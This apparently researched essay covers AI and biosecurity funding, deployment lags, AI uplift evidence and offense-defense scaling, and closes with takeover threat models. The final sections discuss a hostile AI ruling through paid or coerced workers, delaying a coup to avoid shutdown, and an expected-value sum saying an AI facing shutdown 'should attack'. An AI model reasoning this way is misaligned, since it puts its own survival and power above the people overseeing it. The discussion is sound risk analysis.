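**Retroactive funding** pays for work that has already proved useful, on the theory that people can agree more easily about what helped than about what will help. The prospect of payment encourages people to do useful work, and investors can support them until then in return for a share of the payment. This suits software, where a funder can count how many programs depend on a library, better than pandemic defences. Nobody may ever know which air filter prevented an outbreak, and after a successful attack there may be no funder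 left to pay for the work.

### Who is paying in 2025 and 2026

The largest new promise is $25 billion for health research and AI resilience from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. AI resilience is the foundation's term for work that reduces the risks of AI. The foundation hadn't said how quickly it would pay when The Chronicle of Philanthropy covered the commitment in *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, later wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and expected to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. The resilience programme covers protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and cyber-defence for poorer organisations, but also the safety of AI models and the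 effects of AI on young people.

Other foundation money goes to work that offers less direct protection. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $50 million for community organisations.

One grant already pays for a defence directly. The foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to collect nasal swabs in three more cities and, within a year, to get usable results three days after collecting a sample instead of 14. SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money. It also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. SecureBio has restricted the money to its detection work, whose leadership and budgets are separate from those of the team that evaluates models.

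In 2025 the UK government promised a national biosecurity centre, mainly to replace ageing laboratories for animal diseases (*Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment*). In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect new threats and speed up vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's contributions are computing power, model credits and technical help, and that the announcement named no director, site or start date.

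| Funder | Promised | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | Over $130 million in resilience grants being finalised when Zaremba wrote |
| UK government, AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | No period given for spending it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, same lab | Up to £200 million | Credits and services, not cash |
| UK government, biosecurity centre | £1 billion | Mostly for animal-health laboratories |
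| CEPI's donors, 2022 to 2026 | About $1.5 billion pledged at the main summit | CEPI had asked for $3.5 billion |
| Buterin, secure hardware and systems | About $40 million | Committed |

Smaller sums pay for much of the existing work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists biosecurity grants including $570,000 for SecureBio's early-warning project and $2.3 million for the drug company Exscientia. Buterin's organisation Balvi received about $100 million in 2022 from the cryptocurrency he had earlier given to COVID-19 relief in India. UK Defence Innovation offered up to £2 million in a 2026 competition called *Defending against biological threats*. Credits can help researchers design vaccines or analyse sewage, but they can't be used to buy respirators or pay electricians.

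Refitting America's public buildings would cost an estimated $120 to $420 billion, more than private money on this scale can cover. The OpenAI Foundation's entire $25 billion would pay for between 6% and 21% of the work, and $130 million would pay for about 0.1% at most. But 4 to 8% of the $25 billion would buy a reusable half-mask for every essential worker in the United States.

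## Whether AI speeds up defence as much as attack

Money can shorten some stages of a deployment lag, and AI may shorten others. If each stage has to finish before the next begins, the total lag L is the sum of the stages. Making stage 1 faster by a factor s₁, stage 2 by s₂ and so on gives

L = L₁/s₁ + L₂/s₂ + … + Lₙ/sₙ

Suppose a new air-cleaning device needs a year of design, a year of testing, 18 months for standards and funding, six months of manufacturing and a year of installation, or five years in all. If AI made design and testing ten times faster, the total would be

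0.1 + 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.2 years

| Change | Total lag |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| Design and testing ten times faster | 3.2 years |
| Design and testing instant | 3 years |
| Standards and funding ten times faster | 3.65 years |
| Every stage twice as fast | 2.5 years |

Even if design and testing were instant, the other work would still take three years, so a modest speedup at every stage saves more time than a huge speedup in design and testing alone. If attackers get a dangerous capability four months after frontier models have it, a five-year programme has to begin about 56 months before frontier models reach that capability to finish in time, while a 3.2-year programme has to begin about 34 months before.

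### The attacker's stages

An attacker doesn't have to wait for building standards, patients' consent or a vote on public money, but still has to make a plan, obtain materials, learn practical skills and test the weapon. Suppose planning takes a year, obtaining materials and learning skills take another year, and testing takes six months. If AI makes planning ten times faster, the total falls from 2.5 years to 1.6. In this example, the time the defender needs also falls by 36%, from 5 years to 3.2, so the defender has to start 1.6 years before the attacker instead of 2.5.

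That changes if AI can also help with the practical work. If it halved the time needed to acquire materials and skills, the attacker would take only 1.1 years and the defender would need a head start of 2.1 years. These durations are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether AI can teach someone laboratory skills.

Many attackers never complete the attack they plan. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to use biological weapons before its 1995 sarin attack on Tokyo trains, which killed 13 people. Attackers also have to work in secret, so they can't easily hire experts or ask suppliers for advice. A chatbot could partly replace both. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to help design explosive devices. The finding doesn't show how much the tools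 improved the militants' weapons.

### Faster coding and slower delivery

Software is a good test of whether faster work leads to faster delivery, because developers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

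| Output | With all generations of AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is of little use without more of that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next step. For a single step in which the two count equally, this corresponds to

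Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, A is the AI-assisted work and H is the human effort, all starting at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A raises Y by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises Y by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing.

Even the extra releases may not have helped users much. Releases of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either many of the new apps were poor or people were slow to discover them.

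A company can reduce the bottleneck by changing how it reviews work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked developers in June 2025 to double their completed code changes within a year. The developers had unlimited access to AI tools but took ten months to reach the target, submitting 44.3 changes each in April 2026 compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise was a company-wide trend, and the paper's main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46.

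The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse changes more often, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The gain in older projects was 12%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Because hospitals and water companies depend heavily on old software, AI may speed up their software repairs less than these averages suggest.

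Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields. The general pattern probably applies to buildings and medicine, where physical work may limit progress more than it does in software. A school still needs someone to fit the ducts, for example, whereas a software company can let AI review its code. A drug regulator could let AI review more of the evidence, but would risk missing a dangerous side effect. The finding about unused apps applies less well, since millions of people would be waiting for a good vaccine in a pandemic.

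### Drugs and vaccines

Far more people use biology to make medicines than to make weapons, and AI companies are investing in medicine. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic bought a drug-discovery company, Coefficient Bio, and that OpenAI formed partnerships with Ginkgo Bioworks and Retro Biosciences.

Some laboratory work has already become cheaper. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 designed tests for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to run. Over six months, the cost of making a standard test protein fell to $422 a gram, below the previous record of $698. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients partway through, so not all of the saving can be credited to AI. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025)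 reports that GPT-5 made one laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient, but this is the company's own result and covers only that procedure.

AI's effect on clinical trials looks smaller. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 80 to 90% of drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% had passed the second phase, which tests for signs that the drug works. That is close to the usual rate, but the figure is very uncertain because few drugs had got that far.

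AI sped up the design of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule. Around three years of human trials followed before the company published second-phase results in 2025. In the second-phase trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the drug still needed a larger trial, and testing had already taken longer than the design.

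The COVID-19 vaccines show the same limit. Moderna settled on its design in two days, so designing it ten times faster would have saved less than two days out of 11 months. AI could save far more time against a virus like HIV, where scientists have spent decades looking for a design that works.

AI could also help by choosing candidates that are more likely to succeed. Operation Warp Speed had about a 95% chance of at least one success if each of its six vaccines had an independent 40% chance. If better selection raised each vaccine's chance to 60%, three candidates would do almost as well:

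1 − 0.4³ = about 94%

If AI doubled a drug's odds of success, the government would have to pay for half as many trials and factories. But results from phase 2 trials don't yet show that AI improves the odds this much.

The same advances can help an attacker. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how AI helped researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute design complete genomes for 16 viruses that kill *E. coli*. Such viruses might eventually treat infections that antibiotics can't, but people could also misuse the ability to design viruses.

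### Whether AI can teach laboratory skills

AI models can already answer difficult biology questions. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners using only the internet. The beginners using AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

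The results in a physical laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that stood in for producing a virus.

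Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the full sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The top of Hong and colleagues' range for the full sequence is a 2.35-fold increase in the chance of success, from 6.6% to about 16%. People with AI also started more of the tasks and got further through them, which would matter if that progress encouraged more would-be attackers to keep trying.

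Experts had overestimated the success rate and expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and experienced forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 27% of participants with AI would succeed, against 12% of those without it.

Lack of hands-on skill was probably only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 are more accurate. This makes the trial less reassuring, because better advice could help future beginners even if they are no more skilled. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia,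 Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Such a trial would still leave out some of an attacker's difficulties, because Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project.

Trained users may be better than beginners at recognising an AI model's wrong answers and asking it useful questions. If so, unreliable AI helps experts more, which favours defenders because most experts work on medicine or other legitimate research. More reliable models would reduce this advantage. Companies can partly preserve it by giving vetted researchers access to abilities that they withhold from the public, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do, but only until attackers can get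 similar abilities from open-weight models.

### When more investment favours defence

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides become more capable. In both cases, when the two sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit once it is high. An army with few soldiers leaves gaps along its border, which a slightly larger invading force can exploit. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

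A similar argument applies to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have an independent probability p of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. If defenders fix a share s of the flaws they find, the average number left for the attacker to use is

100 × p × (1 − sp)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Every found flaw fixed | Half fixed | 12% fixed |
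|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better bug-finding on both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. But if defenders fix half or less of what they find, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as both sides improve. The last column uses the share of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched by November 2026. That share should rise as maintainers work through the backlog, but until it passes one half, better tools on both sides increase the number of usable flaws in this model.

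Buterin's claim that the "endgame" of computer security favours defenders is about the bottom of the second column. Even if he is right, people first have to get through the dangerous middle period, when a single successful attack on a power grid could do great harm.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern also depends on both sides' efforts growing together. AI could give a small terrorist group abilities it never had, while the main US accounts for pandemic preparedness grow by about 2% a year. In that case, attackers' efforts would grow much faster than defenders'.

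Biology may not follow the pattern. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a developer can remove one permanently for every user. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, and an attacker might alter a pathogen to get around a vaccine. Clean air and respirators fit the pattern better because they work against many pathogens. Once most shared rooms have clean air, an attacker gains less by designing a slightly different virus.

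### Shortening the slow stages

In the five-year example, standards, funding, manufacturing and installation take three years. AI may help with some of this work more than its reputation as a scientific tool suggests. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1% in the wet laboratory.

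This is a survey of opinion, so it doesn't show how much time AI saved. An executive at the alliance said people check every AI draft before it goes to a regulator. Drug companies can write applications faster, but their reviewers and the regulator's staff still have to read them.

Writing a standard can be quick even without AI. ASHRAE announced Standard 241, on controlling airborne infection indoors, almost three years into the pandemic and published it about seven months later. Using AI to write it would have saved at most those seven months, while starting when the pandemic began would have saved years. AI could still help officials compare studies or spot contradictions between a new standard and existing building codes.

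Officials could issue permits faster if AI checked plans for simple mistakes before they saw them. California announced a tool of this kind in April 2025 to help Los Angeles rebuild after wildfires. The state promised quicker approvals, but its announcement included no measurements of them. If AI helps only the applicants, it may make delays worse. A permit office that can approve 100 plans a month can keep up with 90 applications, but if AI lets builders submit 180, its backlog will grow by 80 a month. The office would need faster checks, or rules that allow standard designs without individual review.

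AI can help a school district write a grant application, but a bond still needs voters' approval. AI might help more with design. Software that surveyed a building and drafted the plans might take months off the year that Montana's Evergreen district spent on planning, though an engineer would still have to check the plans.

How much AI could speed up installation depends on the equipment. American classrooms would need about 10 million far-UVC lamps. If each electrician fits ten a day, 4,000 electricians could install them all in a year. The United States has more than 700,000 electricians, so installation labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle for lamps. Ducts and new wiring take much more labour, and small school districts have struggled to find contractors for them. AI could show less experienced workers what to do next and check photographs of the finished job, though someone with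 a licence may still have to approve it. Robots could eventually do some of the work, if factories can build enough of them in time.

Several recent proposals aim to use AI for defence before attackers benefit from it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people can develop useful applications sooner by collecting the right data and setting aside computing power for them. *The Great Refactor*, published by IFP in 2025, proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust by 2030. At the speed of Sumner's port of Bun, nearly 50,000 lines a day, one such project running continuously would take about five and a half years, and several running at once could meet the deadline. Writing the new code is therefore feasible, but persuading maintainers to check it and users to install it would be harder.

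The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is further along because it has already been promised funding and computing power. The official announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that hopes to speed up both the discovery and the testing of vaccines and treatments. Faster testing would shorten one of the longest stages in developing a medicine. But the lab's initial aims don't include installing protective equipment in buildings.

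## How long AI depends on human workers and supply chains

Slow physical work limits a hostile AI as well as its targets. For now, humans repair the power lines, mine the raw materials and run the chip factories that AI depends on. An AI that killed them all would soon lose its electricity and computers. If so, people are safe from extinction for as long as AI needs them, and can use that time to harden buildings and software.

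### Why killing everyone could destroy the AI

Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that both sides can lose a war, because AI depends on people. People run the power plants and make replacement parts. GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Each step has only a few key suppliers, spread around the world, and their engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship.

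The power would probably fail long before the chips did, but even an AI with its own solar panels would be limited by how long its chips lasted. Suppose the chips' ages are evenly spread and each one lasts six years. Half would stop working within three years and all of them within six. An AI that could get by on a tenth of them would have 5.4 years to learn how to make more, or longer if it had stored spares. A commenter on the post says it overlooks partial solutions, and a stockpile of chips would be one.

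RAND, an American research institute, also treats AI's dependence on people as a barrier to human extinction. Its researchers studied nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. According to The Sociable, they concluded that in each case an AI would need the goal of killing everyone, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

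An AI could learn the necessary skills before attacking. AI Impacts replies that it would have to practise, and that people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people may arrange the practice themselves. A chip company that expected to save money would let an AI run its factory, and investors would approve.

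The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so wants to survive. AI Impacts points out that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power, but accepts that it might still kill people and destroy itself in the process. The AI's dependence on people also does not restrain a terrorist who uses it, since he may not care whether the chip factories survive.

### What a self-sufficient AI would need

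In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines when AI would stop depending on humans. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that the AIs rely on.

At first the AIs would only have to keep the power on and replace whatever wore out. They could run more copies of themselves for a while by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require new chips, and therefore mines, factories and power stations. Eventually they would run short of some materials and have to invent substitutes.

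An AI that only knew how to do all this wouldn't qualify. If people still maintained the power plants, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between ability and use to last long. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is less regulated than most and already automates what it can.

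Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years of her January 2026 post and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this is far too soon. The two debated it in Asterisk later that year, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More than 50% | Very unlikely |
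| Within 20 years | Not stated | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | Not stated | 10 to 20% |

A five-year refit of public buildings that started in December 2026 would finish 11 months after Cotra's early date of January 2031, four years before her ten-year mark, and more than 40 years before Lee's median.

### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Lee bases his forecast on the history of robots in public places. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robot company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

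Cotra and Lee disagree about what most limits today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects it is their brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are the bigger limit. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which a human hand judges with a huge number of touch sensors.

Manufacturers say they are closing this gap. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that a spin-off of AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has produced more than 15,000 dexterous hands and sells one with touch sensing over its whole surface. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show what the hand can do in a mine. Better software may also make up for poor hands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that one company's robots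 do high-precision work with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

The need for repair may be harder to overcome. Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. AgiBot told the Global Times, in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

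A simple formula shows how much durability matters. If factories make P robots a year and each lasts T years, the working fleet eventually settles at

N = P × T

Factories that build 10 million robots a year can sustain a fleet of 100 million if each robot lasts ten years. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, the same factories would sustain about 190,000.

Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these jobs by then, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. Cotra also thinks AI may become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and trial and error.

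Lee accepts that companies will try, but he expects that chipmakers have already automated most of the routine work, and that people remain because machines break in unexpected ways. Other factories have also needed people. At Baosteel's "dark factory" in Shanghai, AI has reduced human intervention from once every three minutes to once every 30, or 48 times a day, according to a manager quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy*. In the 1980s General Motors tried to build a factory that needed no people, but its robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed it, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*.

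Cotra also sees a route that doesn't need humanoid robots. Superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct laboratory research that produced microscopic, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. He compares it to flight, where engineers have built excellent aeroplanes but still can't build a bird. Neither has evidence that could settle the question, because the answer depends on how quickly a mind far beyond any human's could invent new technology. If Cotra is right about this route, much of her shorter forecast could hold even if robots improve slowly for a decade.

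### From thousands of robots to millions

For the robot route, the size of the task depends on how many bodies the AIs would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI. If factories start at 10,000 humanoid robots a year, output passes 10 million after ten doublings:

10,000 × 2^10 = 10.24 million

Ten doublings take ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. By then the factories would have made about 20 million robots in total at the slower rate, or 14 million at the faster one. If none had worn out, either total would be near the bottom of Cotra's range.

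Manufacturers already ship humanoid robots by the thousands. Omdia, a research firm cited by Fortune (2026), counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports about 16,000 installed that year. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary more widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts shipments at about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research (2026) puts them above 22,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

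A twofold disagreement amounts to one doubling, or six to twelve months at these growth rates, so it matters far less than future growth. Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. From there, output would pass 10 million in 2034 if it doubled once a year, or in 2030 if it doubled twice a year.

Most forecasters expect roughly the slower pace. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Both are far below 10 million.

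Few of the existing robots do the kind of work that AI depends on, so rising shipments don't necessarily make AI less dependent on people. IDC reports that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, manufacturing received 13% of shipments and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that another 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter, but that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

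Denain and Rivière asked how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They found that humanoid output doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, but warned that this figure comes from a tiny market where most purchases are for research and publicity. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world production of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

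By one estimate, if a surge in demand came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible if suppliers expanded aggressively. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of car plants, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures assume that people manage the expansion, and they don't include the effect of robots helping to make more robots.

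### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from that missing feedback in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It describes three stages and calls its estimates rough.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them from moment to moment, while other AIs planned the work of whole factories. Forethought estimates that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs into manual work would double it again, which it rounds to a total of about ten times. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI becomes good enough at planning.

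In the next stage, autonomous robot factories can make all the parts of more machines, so growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. Forethought estimates the initial speed by comparing American manufacturing's annual output with the value of its buildings and equipment. Output is about half that value, so factories devoted entirely to copying themselves would take about two years to double. Good AI management might shorten that to a year or less.

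It also considers a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six employees earning $40,000 each. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of new factories would lengthen the doubling time again, to roughly a year. Forethought's appendix concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years.

Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The table shows how long nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take if the first doubling took one year.

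| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for a 512-fold increase |
|---|---|
| Growth rate never changes | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

If the first doubling took three years, every figure would triple, so the starting speed matters as much as the learning. Nobody has yet seen a factory that copies itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build larger things. Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones and fruit flies can double their numbers in days. The comparison shows that physics allows such growth, but it is little evidence of when anyone could engineer it.

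In *AI 2027*, the build-up goes through the first two stages very quickly. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones where AI plans everything, and workers with smartphones and augmented-reality glasses build factories to its instructions. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. In the scenario, such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can still trade with people.

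Growing from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to a million a month, or 12 million a year, in two years would mean multiplying output by about 15 each year. In Denain and Rivière's wartime examples, the fastest annual growth was 4.65-fold, for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *AI 2027*, since its robots needn't be humanoids, the world already makes about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and its factories have superintelligent managers. But those managers would still need time to build factories and make gears, so the scenario's date looks early even if its general direction is right. Davidson's remark that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out also applies to the attacker.

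### Ruling through people

Even if robots take decades to replace human workers, AI's dependence on those workers protects people from extinction much better than from losing control. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027, before human workers build the robot factories, and die two and a half years after losing it. Cotra also thinks AI could take over the world and stay firmly in control while relying on people for important physical work.

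AI Impacts thinks an AI would struggle to enslave or persuade all the workers it needed, because they live in many countries. But an AI wouldn't have to convert power-station staff to its cause. They already work for wages, and most would keep working if a government secretly steered by an AI gave the orders. The workers in *AI 2027* come for the high pay and think they are helping their country.

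An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep most of society functioning. Cotra points out that if it needs only thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly work for a hostile AI, it would have 800,000 volunteers out of eight billion people, which is far too few today but more than enough if the AI needs 5,000.

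Lee doubts that the number will fall so low for a long time. Robots might do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the rest, and the same is true of work in crawl spaces and on telephone poles all over the world. He does think an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

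An AI's need for some workers doesn't protect everyone else. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of the world's population. They would need food, medicine and schools for their children, so the AI would have to keep many other people alive too, but perhaps not billions. It would also have to protect the people it needed from any pathogen it released.

A hostile AI that still depends on people has more reason to seize institutions than to start a pandemic. While that dependence lasts, secure software, local control of the police and reliable sources of information would do more against it than air filters. The filters would still help against terrorists and natural outbreaks, and they would need to be in place before the AI could do without people.

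An AI that still needs human workers might wait before trying to seize power, depending on its prospects. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI could attempt a coup in December 2027 but waits because people might still shut it down. It then gains power by being useful. Waiting gives people time to build defences, but they may also hand more of the economy over to AI in that time.

Dependence also changes the earlier calculation of when an attack pays, because the AI has to survive its own victory. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding, and afterwards the AI has a 50% chance of keeping itself running. If lasting success is worth 100 and anything else is worth nothing, attacking is worth

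0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40

An AI whose present position is worth 90 should wait, but one about to be shut down, whose position is worth only 10, should attack even though it would probably destroy itself.

### Signs that dependence is shrinking

There may be no clear moment when AI stops needing people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the change into three milestones for both AI research and AI production (the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants). At adequacy, removing all the humans would no longer stop output completely. At parity, removing the AIs would slow output more than removing the humans would. At supremacy, removing the humans would increase output. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy or may already have reached it, and that this would be hard to notice because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely manage it.

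Production is easier to observe. Cotra and Lee largely agree on what they would watch in robotics over the next two or three years.

| Indicator | Change that would suggest less dependence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | They handle delicate and unfamiliar objects | Makers claim full-surface touch sensing |
| Humanoid output | It keeps doubling at least once a year | Over 38,000 shipped by September, on Counterpoint's count |
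| Cost | It falls well below a worker's wages | Parts for a Chinese robot cost about $35,000 in 2025; Bank of America expects less than $17,000 by 2030 |
| Repair | Robots work for years with little human help | Shipment counts don't show how many still work |
| General-purpose control | Robots cope with new tasks and changed surroundings | Early demonstrations; most factory projects are still trials |

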